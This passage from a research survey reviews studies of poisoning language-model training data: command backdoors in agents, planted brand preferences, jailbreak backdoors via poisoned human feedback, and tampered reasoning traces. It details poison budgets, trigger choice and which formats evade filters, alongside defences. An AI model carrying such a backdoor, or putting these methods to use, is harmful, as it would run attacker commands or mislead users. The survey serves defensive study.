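| Ordinary string | 0.6 billion | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% |
| Ordinary string | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% |
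| Ordinary string | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% |

The average rises with model size for both triggers. With the ordinary string, even the lowest-scoring 4-billion-parameter run scored higher than every 1.7-billion-parameter run. The trend is much less certain with the rare string because the ranges for different sizes overlap heavily.

The researchers prefer the 32-try figure because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. But that figure comes from repeating the same prompt. With the rare string, the 4-billion model issued the command in 1.8% of all tries, and those successes fell on only 10.5% of the prompts. On those prompts it succeeded in roughly one try in six. If the trigger instead appeared in 32 different tasks, the chance of at least one success at the average rate would be

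$$1-(1-0.018)^{32}\approx 0.44$$

or 44%. The single-try rate is therefore more useful for estimating the risk across many different tasks, and the 32-try rate for estimating how many tasks are vulnerable at all.

The tests may exaggerate the difference between the triggers. The ordinary-string prompts were requests to set up software or machines, to which downloading and running a script is a plausible response. The rare-string prompts were unrelated tasks, such as finding files, and the researchers had excluded requests for downloads or installation. When they removed the rare string from its prompts, poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries. They report no such test for the setup requests. Unpoisoned models never issued the command, so the poison clearly caused it, but the 92.7% may reflect the type of request as well as the company's name.

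The paths in the test had not appeared in any poisoned document. The model did just as well on them as on the paths it had seen, so it must have learned something more general than a list of paths.

Declarations worked far better than demonstrations. When poisoned with demonstrations, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command at least once on only 3.2% of prompts with the ordinary string and on practically none with the rare string. The researchers suggest that clean chats can overwrite a reply pattern but are less likely to correct something the model treats as a fact. Their measurements don't quite establish this, because demonstrations also scored close to zero before any clean fine-tuning. The backdoor might never have worked outside the chat formats in the poison, in which case post-training had little to overwrite.

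Poisoned models did about as well as unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks and ordinary command-line tasks.

### Smaller budgets for the same backdoor

A rate of 0.1% means 100 million poisoned tokens here, or roughly 500,000 documents of 200 tokens each. If each document had a 4% chance of survival, as estimated for a planted comment, the attacker would have to post more than 12 million documents. Results at the lower rates are therefore more relevant to an attacker who publishes text on the web.

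At a poison rate of 0.0005%, about as much poisoned text as in the 250-document study, the 4-billion-parameter model's success rate with the rare string falls from 1.4% to 0.07% when only single tries are counted, or about 22 successes in 32,000. That is more than the zero successes without the string, but it would be of little use to an attacker.

In a few runs of the command study, the corpus also grew with the model while the number of poisoned documents stayed the same. The table shows the share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries after post-training. Each figure comes from a single run, and a dash means no run was reported.

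| Trigger and poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string, 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Rare string, 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string, 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary string, 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary string, 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

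None of the runs with 250 documents succeeded in implanting this backdoor, although 250 had been enough for gibberish. The documents here were shorter, about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, so 250 of them contained about an eighth as much poisoned text.

The 50,000-document runs are too erratic to show whether a constant number of poisoned documents is enough. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8%, more than in any of the three runs where it saw ten times as many poisoned documents in a larger corpus. This could be chance, or the extra clean text could have weakened the backdoor. Chance also affects the apparent drop at lower poisoning rates, because the researchers compared them with a 0.1% run that happened to be the best of three. It scored 20.0%, and the weakest scored 3.8%.

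### Effects that appear only after fine-tuning

The command backdoor looked weakest before post-training. With the ordinary string and declarations, one of the three 4-billion runs scored 1.3% straight after pretraining, but all three scored at least 83.8% after supervised fine-tuning. DPO and reinforcement learning then changed the average by less than two percentage points.

The clean fine-tuning data taught the model the chat format and how to answer with commands, and the model could then act on what it had learned from the poisoned documents. The low score before fine-tuning is therefore a poor baseline for measuring how much of the backdoor was lost.

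Test questions that accidentally leak into training data can behave in a similar way. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four existing models on 25 billion tokens and put five copies of some maths and coding test questions into the first 2 billion. The contaminated models at first did better on those tests, but their advantage had almost disappeared after they trained on the remaining clean text. It returned after fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on clean data, exceeding two percentage points in nearly every comparison.

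In that experiment, post-training trained the model on the same kinds of task as the leaked questions, and an attacker can't usually count on that overlap. Kocyigit and Yildirim also didn't measure how much the gap varies between training runs. Still, the result is a good reason to test for poison after post-training as well as before it.

Traces of individual documents can also survive post-training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compares two OLMo 2 models, only one of which had trained on certain documents. After both models went through the same fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, about nine tenths of the average statistical difference between them on those documents remained, though the documents that showed it most strongly were often different ones. A surviving trace doesn't mean the model would act on what the document says.

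### A planted preference that faded in larger models

Graf and colleagues found the opposite trend with size. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on poison that favoured one company or product over a rival, then ran supervised fine-tuning on each model with clean chat and safety examples.

To measure the preference, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to two answers that were identical except for the swapped names. The table shows how many percentage points the poison shifted this preference at a 0.1% poisoning rate, compared with an unpoisoned model of the same size.

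| Parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Share of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

More poison didn't strengthen the attack in the largest model. After fine-tuning, the model's preference had shifted by 2.3 points at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, 3.3 at 0.01% and 2.6 at 0.1%. The test used 20 held-out comparisons for each of three pairs of names, so differences this small could easily be noise. The fall from about 19 points to between one and three is much more convincing.

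The poison's format also affected how well it lasted. Texts with labels marking the question and answer left a small effect in the 1.3-billion-parameter model. When Graf and colleagues removed the labels, which made the poison look more like ordinary comments, the effect after fine-tuning was 9.0 points in the smallest model but −0.3 in the largest. The version that would be hardest to filter therefore lasted least well in larger models.

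### Why the two trends might differ

The two experiments differ in so many ways that they don't directly contradict each other.

| | *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | Graf and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | A command, when a trigger is present | A preference, with no trigger |
| Measure | The model writes the command at least once in 32 tries | The model considers one prepared answer more likely |
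| Parameters | 0.6 to 4 billion | 65 million to 1.3 billion |
| Training tokens | 100 billion for every size | About 40 per parameter |
| Poisoned texts at 0.1% | Roughly 500,000 varied documents | 40 short texts, repeated |
| Post-training | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Persistence in larger models | Higher | Lower |

The command went through more stages of post-training than the preference, so the extra stages can't explain why it lasted better. The amount of poison can't explain why the preference faded either. At a fixed poisoning rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model saw about 52 million poisoned tokens and their smallest about 2.6 million.

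The trigger is a more promising explanation. Clean examples do little to weaken a backdoor whose trigger they don't contain, but a preference without a trigger affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes directly. If larger models learn more from the same fine-tuning data, they might lose more of a preference while keeping a backdoor. However, Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences persisted in models with up to 7 billion parameters, even after DPO. They spread their poison over 100 comparisons, so each got only about a million tokens. The absence of a trigger therefore can't be the whole explanation.

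The variety of the poisoned texts may be part of the explanation. At about 50 tokens per text, the largest model of Graf and colleagues would have seen each of its 40 texts roughly 26,000 times. It may have learned a preference tied to a few wordings, while more varied documents would encourage a more general association. Zhang and colleagues used 40 different questions for each comparison, but they also covered many more comparisons. No experiment has changed the variety of the texts while keeping everything else fixed, so this explanation remains a guess.

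Graf and colleagues' measurements could also exaggerate how much the preference faded. They tested each model in the same format as its poison before fine-tuning and in the new chat format afterwards, so some of the preference that seemed lost might still have been present in the old format. The command experiment, by contrast, used the agent's chat format for all tests, which favoured the model after fine-tuning. Testing every model in both formats would help separate forgetting from the effect of changing the format.

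What the clean data covers probably matters too. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean DPO on data about harmful requests deactivated a backdoor that made models answer such requests. The researchers had planted that backdoor during supervised fine-tuning. In the command experiment, DPO taught safer answers in conversation and left the backdoor almost unchanged. But clean examples of the same kind of task are evidently not always enough, because the fine-tuning in that experiment included tens of thousands of clean command-line examples and didn't remove the backdoor either.

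The command study predicts that models at commercial scale will be at least as vulnerable as its 4-billion-parameter model. Three model sizes, each trained on the same amount of text, are weak evidence for that prediction. A better test would plant both the command and the preference in the same series of models, keep the number of training tokens per parameter constant, and use the same post-training.

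### Poison that never shows the planted behaviour

The poisoned documents in these experiments contain the behaviour or a statement of it, so a filter could in principle look for either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught language models to associate a secret prompt with a secret response even though neither appeared in the training data. They intended the method to help dataset owners detect whether somebody had trained on their data, but an attacker could use the same idea.

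Bouaziz and colleagues used gradient matching, as in *Witches' Brew*, with the secret prompt and response in place of the mislabelled picture. This is harder with text than with images because an attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel. They therefore searched over probabilities for each token and then converted the result into text.

The models had 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters and were pretrained on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. The poisoning still had some effect at 0.001%, which is 50,000 tokens for a 360-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion.

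These budgets are small partly because the test was easy to pass. Bouaziz and colleagues checked whether the secret response was among the model's most likely next tokens, for example its top 20. With about 49,000 possible tokens, the chance of this happening by accident for one randomly chosen token is

$$\frac{20}{49{,}136}\approx 0.04\%$$

so a few matches are very strong evidence that the model trained on the poison. For the 1.4-billion model, the probability of getting the result by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. But a token in the top 20 may still be one the model would seldom produce. The figure shows near-certain detection, which is enough for the owner of a dataset but not for someone who wants to control what a model does.

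The larger models were more sensitive to the poison, but the 1.4-billion-parameter model also trained on twice as much text as the others, so the same poisoning rate exposed it to more poison. Poison designed on one size of model worked on the others, and poison designed on larger models was stronger.

An attacker using indirect poison needs to know the victim's tokenizer and general architecture, and must have enough computing power to train a surrogate. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't show that the poison works with a different tokenizer. Their poisoned texts also read as nonsense, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. An attacker who states the behaviour in ordinary prose needs far less knowledge and is less likely to lose the text to such a filter. Bouaziz and colleagues left the effect of post-training to future work, so indirect poison hasn't yet been shown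 to survive it, which is what matters most for an attacker limited to pretraining.

### Checking what survives in a large model

Many developers now end pretraining with a phase of carefully selected text, often called mid-training. The command study did not include this phase and describes the phase's effect on the poison as unknown. Mid-training could weaken the poison by adding clean data near the end, or it could give more weight to any poisoned document that passes the selection.

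Zhang and colleagues propose that developers put harmless backdoors into a large training run at several poisoning rates and test for them after every stage, to find out how poison behaves in a full-sized model. This would cost far less than training extra models, and it would show how well the backdoors persist through the developer's own post-training. It would also leave known backdoors in the model, so the developer would have to choose behaviour that could do no damage if someone else discovered the trigger.

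Developers can defend an agent without removing every backdoor. The command study recommends checking actions before they run, limiting what the agent may access, and asking a person to confirm risky commands. These measures can work even if developers don't know the trigger, which is useful when the trigger is an ordinary part of a user's request. They suit an attack that ends in a visible command, but would not catch a chatbot that slightly favours one company's products.

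## Poison supplied during post-training

Less training follows post-training than pretraining, so there is less chance that later training will weaken or remove poison supplied at this stage. But this poison is harder for an outsider to supply. Post-training datasets are smaller than a web crawl and come from fewer, better-known suppliers, and developers can check them more closely.

The same number of poisoned samples makes up a larger share of a smaller dataset. If an attacker poisons 100 of the 10,000 samples in a training set, the poisoning rate is 1%. If the set has 1,000,000 samples, 100 poisoned samples give a rate of 0.01%, and the attacker would need 10,000 to reach 1%.

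The higher share doesn't always help the attacker. In the fine-tuning runs of Souly and colleagues, 50 to 90 samples were enough for a simple backdoor at every dataset size they tried, so 100 might work in either set. A higher share also makes the poison easier to find. If a reviewer reads 200 samples picked at random and can recognise a poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{200}\approx 0.87\qquad\text{or}\qquad 1-(1-0.0001)^{200}\approx 0.02$$

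or 87% in the small set and 2% in the large one. The attacker can escape this only with samples that a reviewer wouldn't recognise.

In every experiment below, the researchers put the poison into the dataset themselves, so the results show what a model learns from a given amount of poison, but not whether a contractor, vendor or dataset publisher could get that amount past a developer.

### Instructions

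In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone who contributes a few examples to a supervised fine-tuning set could change how the model treats a particular name. The scenario was plausible because the open collection they used invited anyone to submit tasks, and OpenAI had trained on prompts from its users.

In one study, researchers fine-tuned models on ten classification datasets of about 500 samples each, after adding poisoned samples to five of them. Each poisoned sample was a negative text that mentioned a film character but carried a positive label. The researchers then tested the models on negative texts from 13 other tasks that mentioned the same character. With 100 poisoned samples, or about 2% of the training data, a model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive.

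The attack was weaker when every label had to be correct, which is closer to the situation of a contributor whose work is reviewed. Under this constraint, 100 samples produced a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 produced 77.6%.

Wan and colleagues also tried to spoil the model's output on any task that involved the name. With 756 poisoned samples in only two of the 756 training tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points when the name appeared, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number of samples over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points. An attacker who contributes a single task may therefore do less damage than one who can spread the same number of samples over many tasks.

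The model learned the poisoned samples more slowly than ordinary ones, so stopping training early is a simple defence. Training for two passes through the data instead of ten reduced the misclassification rate from 92.8% to 21.4%, but lowered ordinary accuracy by 4.5%.

This is good evidence that poisoning one task can affect a model's behavior on another. It is weaker evidence about what public contributors could do, because the researchers didn't submit anything to a real collection, and 5,000 training samples is small even for post-training.

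### Model size and who supplies the bad data

Larger models were easier to poison in the experiment with positive labels, but the largest model was more resistant in the attack on all tasks. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of size more systematically, using 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each training set contained 5,000 samples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful, and the models trained on it for five epochs.

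The study's three experiments represent three different situations, and only one of them involves an outside data provider, so the study is easy to misread. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| What the model learns | Who supplies the bad data | Trend with model size |
|---|---|---|
| To answer harmful requests | A customer who supplies the whole fine-tuning set and hides harmful examples in it | Larger models learned more (p = 0.001) |
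| A negative view of one politician | Nobody on purpose: a developer collects unbalanced news | Larger models learned more (p = 0.022) |
| To write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year | A web author who hopes a developer will collect the text | Same direction, but unclear (p = 0.129) |

The evidence is therefore weakest for the outside attacker. Most of the OpenAI models the team tested didn't learn the code backdoor either, though GPT-4o mini partly learned it at the 2% rate. The web author in the experiment also supplied at least 0.5% of a small fine-tuning set, and Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that the real share could be orders of magnitude lower.

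In one series, Google's Gemma 2, larger versions learned less of the harmful behaviour. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to learn more is statistically significant in all three experiments after five passes, but the series shouldn't be excluded just because it doesn't fit. Bowen and colleagues suggest that training on another model's outputs may have made its larger versions more robust, or that its smallest version may be unusually vulnerable. Until the cause is known, a developer can't assume that a larger model will be easier to poison.

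### Human preferences

An annotator who compares answers has less direct influence than one who writes them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the comparisons train only a reward model, which scores the chatbot's answers, and those scores then train the chatbot. A malicious annotator must corrupt the reward model enough to change the chatbot's behaviour too.

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) measured both steps. The attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants the chatbot to comply with any harmful request when the trigger is present. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by adding the trigger to a random part of a public dataset and reversing the annotators' choices there.

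The table shows how often the 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the safer of two answers the higher score. The numbers of comparisons for 3% and 5% are calculated from the size of the dataset.

| Poisoned share | Poisoned comparisons | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
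| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the chatbot trained on its scores acquired the backdoor only when about 5% were poisoned. This was true of chatbots with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

Part of the reason may be that 0.5% poison corrupts the reward model only weakly. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so a model at 42.5% barely distinguishes harmful answers from harmless ones and prefers the harmful ones only slightly. With 5% poison, it prefers the harmful answer in about 72% of pairs. The attacker also can't write the chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning, so the chatbot has to produce harmful answers itself before the reward model can reinforce them. With more poison, more of the training prompts contain the trigger.

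A 3% share was enough if the attacker targeted only one harmful topic, or if the chatbot was trained on the prompts twice. Two passes at 3% still produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, although they exposed the chatbot to more poisoned prompts in total. Rando and Tramèr take this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number. But repeating a prompt isn't the same as adding a different one, and they didn't vary the size of the dataset, so the question remains open for preference data.

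If all annotators do the same amount of work, 5% is the entire output of one annotator in 20. That would be a lot for one infiltrator in a large workforce, but not for a vendor that supplies much of the data. Rando and Tramèr say this share might be impractical. They also assume that nobody checks the labels, that the same person writes a request and ranks the answers, and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts for reinforcement learning. A developer can change each of these practices, for example by having a second person rank the answers so that the author of a poisoned prompt no longer controls the label.

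A model trained with DPO can also learn a preference without that preference fully showing in its output. In a test in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the preference pairs favoured answers with a negative view of AI when a certain kind of input appeared. The trained models assigned such answers a higher probability, but this carried over only partly to the answers they wrote.

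### How much the result varies between models

The outcome of a preference attack also depends heavily on the model. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) applied the same attacks to 22 open models, using DPO in the main experiments. One attack poisoned 3% of 160,800 preference pairs, or about 4,800, by adding a trigger to the request and rewriting the preferred answer to mention a chosen company, politician or political topic.

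On average over four such subjects, the trigger made Yi-1.5-9B mention the subject less than 1 percentage point more often than a clean model did, while it made Qwen-1.5-14B mention it 82 points more often. Model size didn't explain the difference. In the Llama 2 series, the increase was 67 points for the 7B model and 12 for the 13B model. In the Qwen 2.5 series, it was 8 points for the smallest model, 78 for the 14B model and 54 for the 32B model.

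The choice of trigger mattered just as much. For one subject and one model, replacing the trigger raised the effect from 6 to 97 points with the same poison budget. Whether poisoning 3% of the preference data is enough therefore depends on the model and the trigger.

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly in a straight line. For Llama-3-8B and a car company, the fitted formula is

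$$\log f = 143.37\,r-7.41\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f\approx 0.0006\,e^{143.37\,r}$$

where f is the share of answers that mention the company and r is the poisoning rate, both as fractions. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. The formula suggests the opposite. At a rate of 0.1%, it gives a mention rate of 0.07%, compared with 0.06% without poison. At 3%, it gives about 4.5%. Most of the effect comes at the higher rates, which a small contributor can't reach.

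However, the formulas are too rough to estimate a poison budget. For Qwen-1.5-14B and the same company, the formula predicts about 6.5% at a poisoning rate of 3%, while the main results show an increase of 65 points.

The benchmark's other attack lowered the quality of answers when the trigger was present. Fu and colleagues carried it out by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 3,098 pairs, 5% of a different dataset. Helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points, depending on the model, but honesty scores by at most 12. A model can also extend such a backdoor to triggers that were not in the training data. When the trigger was a statement of the current year, poison that used two particular years also worked for the next two.

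Both attacks assume a supplier with more control than most annotators have. An annotator who only ranks answers can't rewrite them to mention a company. In the attack on quality, the attacker scored the whole dataset and picked the pairs that would do the most damage while looking least suspicious. A publisher of a preference dataset could do this, but a single annotator couldn't, because they see only their own assignments.

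### Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. Developers can teach a model to reason by fine-tuning it on questions with traces and answers, and many such datasets are public. *Thought-Transfer* (Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who publishes one of these datasets with some of the traces altered. The attacker leaves the questions and final answers unchanged, so checking the answers does not reveal the tampering.

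The attacker knows that developers will use the dataset for supervised fine-tuning, but not which model they will train or with what settings. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-14B Instruct and a dataset of 1,000 samples, ten of which (1%) had altered traces. The programming experiment used 200 altered traces among 20,000 samples, also 1%. The researchers tested each model on 100 questions about a subject that the training questions didn't cover.

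| Intended behaviour | Subject of the altered samples | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend an invented chemistry textbook | Chemistry problems | 79% |
| Explain a chemical concept wrongly | Chemistry problems | 43% |
| Recommend a particular privacy service | Chemistry problems | 69% |
| Exaggerate how well such services protect users | Chemistry problems | 22% |
| Use the wrong software library | Varied programming tasks | 98% |

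The attack's success rate rose from 0% without poison to more than 80% when 2% of the traces, or 20, were altered. Getting the model to add a recommendation was much easier than getting it to repeat a false claim. Chaudhari and colleagues suggest that this is because a false claim conflicts with correct information from pretraining, while a recommendation for an invented textbook does not.

The poisoned models also did better on standard tests than the model had before fine-tuning. In the privacy-service experiment, scores rose from 78.0% to 88.2% on a set of maths problems and from 39.4% to 51.0% on graduate-level science questions. A developer who judged the dataset by such scores would want to keep it. The improvement came from the reasoning data as a whole, since changing the poisoning rate made little difference to the scores. Smaller models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, got worse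 on the tests after training on the same data, so their developers would have less reason to adopt it.

Later training did little to remove the behaviour. Further fine-tuning of the 14-billion-parameter model on clean traces reduced the attack's success rate only from 81% to 80%. Two passes of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter model, using 10,000 pairs of good and bad mathematical reasoning, reduced it from 60% to 51%, but the maths score also fell from 63.8% to 51.2%. The clean data covered other subjects, so this wasn't a strong test.

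The questions have nothing to do with the targeted subject, but the altered traces openly mention the textbook or the service, so a reviewer might well question why a chemistry solution recommends a privacy service. Chaudhari and colleagues tested two automatic checks. One looked for traces to which a language model assigned low probability, and it removed slightly more of the clean samples than of the poisoned ones. The other used a strong language model to rate each trace's consistency. At a threshold that wrongly removed 14% of clean traces, it caught between 18% and 41% of the poisoned ones, depending on how the attacker had inserted the text. They didn't report a search for names that recur in traces where they don't belong, which would be an obvious next check.

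A poisoned dataset could plausibly reach a real model, since people download the popular reasoning datasets thousands of times a month. But the researchers didn't publish a poisoned one to see whether anyone would use it, and a download doesn't mean that somebody trained a model on the data. The publisher also can't control how a developer combines the dataset with others. Ten altered traces would make up only 0.001% of a combined set of a million samples, and the experiments don't show whether they would still have an effect. The researchers mixed in other data only after the model had learned the behaviour.

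### Synthetic data

Developers also train models on text written by other models, which can pass on a trait that a reader can't find in the text. Cloud and colleagues (2025) discovered this effect and called it subliminal learning. In the procedure described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), researchers instruct a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and train a "student" model on those numbers. When later asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes says cats, although its training data never mentioned them.

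Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in an open model with 7 billion parameters. Other researchers have since reported it in a version of Gemma 3.

The original effect required teacher and student to share a base model. A simplified calculation shows why that could matter. Suppose both start from the same parameters and the teacher has acquired its trait through a small change δ. Let J describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in the parameters. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. A training step of size η that makes the student copy those outputs changes the student's parameters by about ηJᵀJδ. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's change gives

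$$\delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^{2}\ge 0$$

The result is never negative, so the step doesn't lead away from the teacher's change and usually leads partly towards it, even if the outputs are only numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, J differs between them and the argument fails. Real training involves larger changes and sampled text, so the calculation explains the tendency but doesn't predict its strength.

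The need for a shared base model limits an outside attacker. A developer who pretrains a new model keeps its parameters private, at least until release, so a data vendor can't use that model as a teacher. Companies that fine-tune an open model are more exposed, since an attacker can download the same model and use it to generate the training data.

The limit may not apply to all hidden traits. The *Phantom Transfer* attack of Draganov and colleagues reportedly works when the two models are different, so a developer can't rely on a different base model for protection. The training method might also matter. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's parameters may be less vulnerable to the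 original effect.

Buyers of synthetic data can ask which model generated it and with what instructions, and they can generate sensitive data themselves. Reading the samples won't help much, because a list of numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats looks like any other list of numbers.
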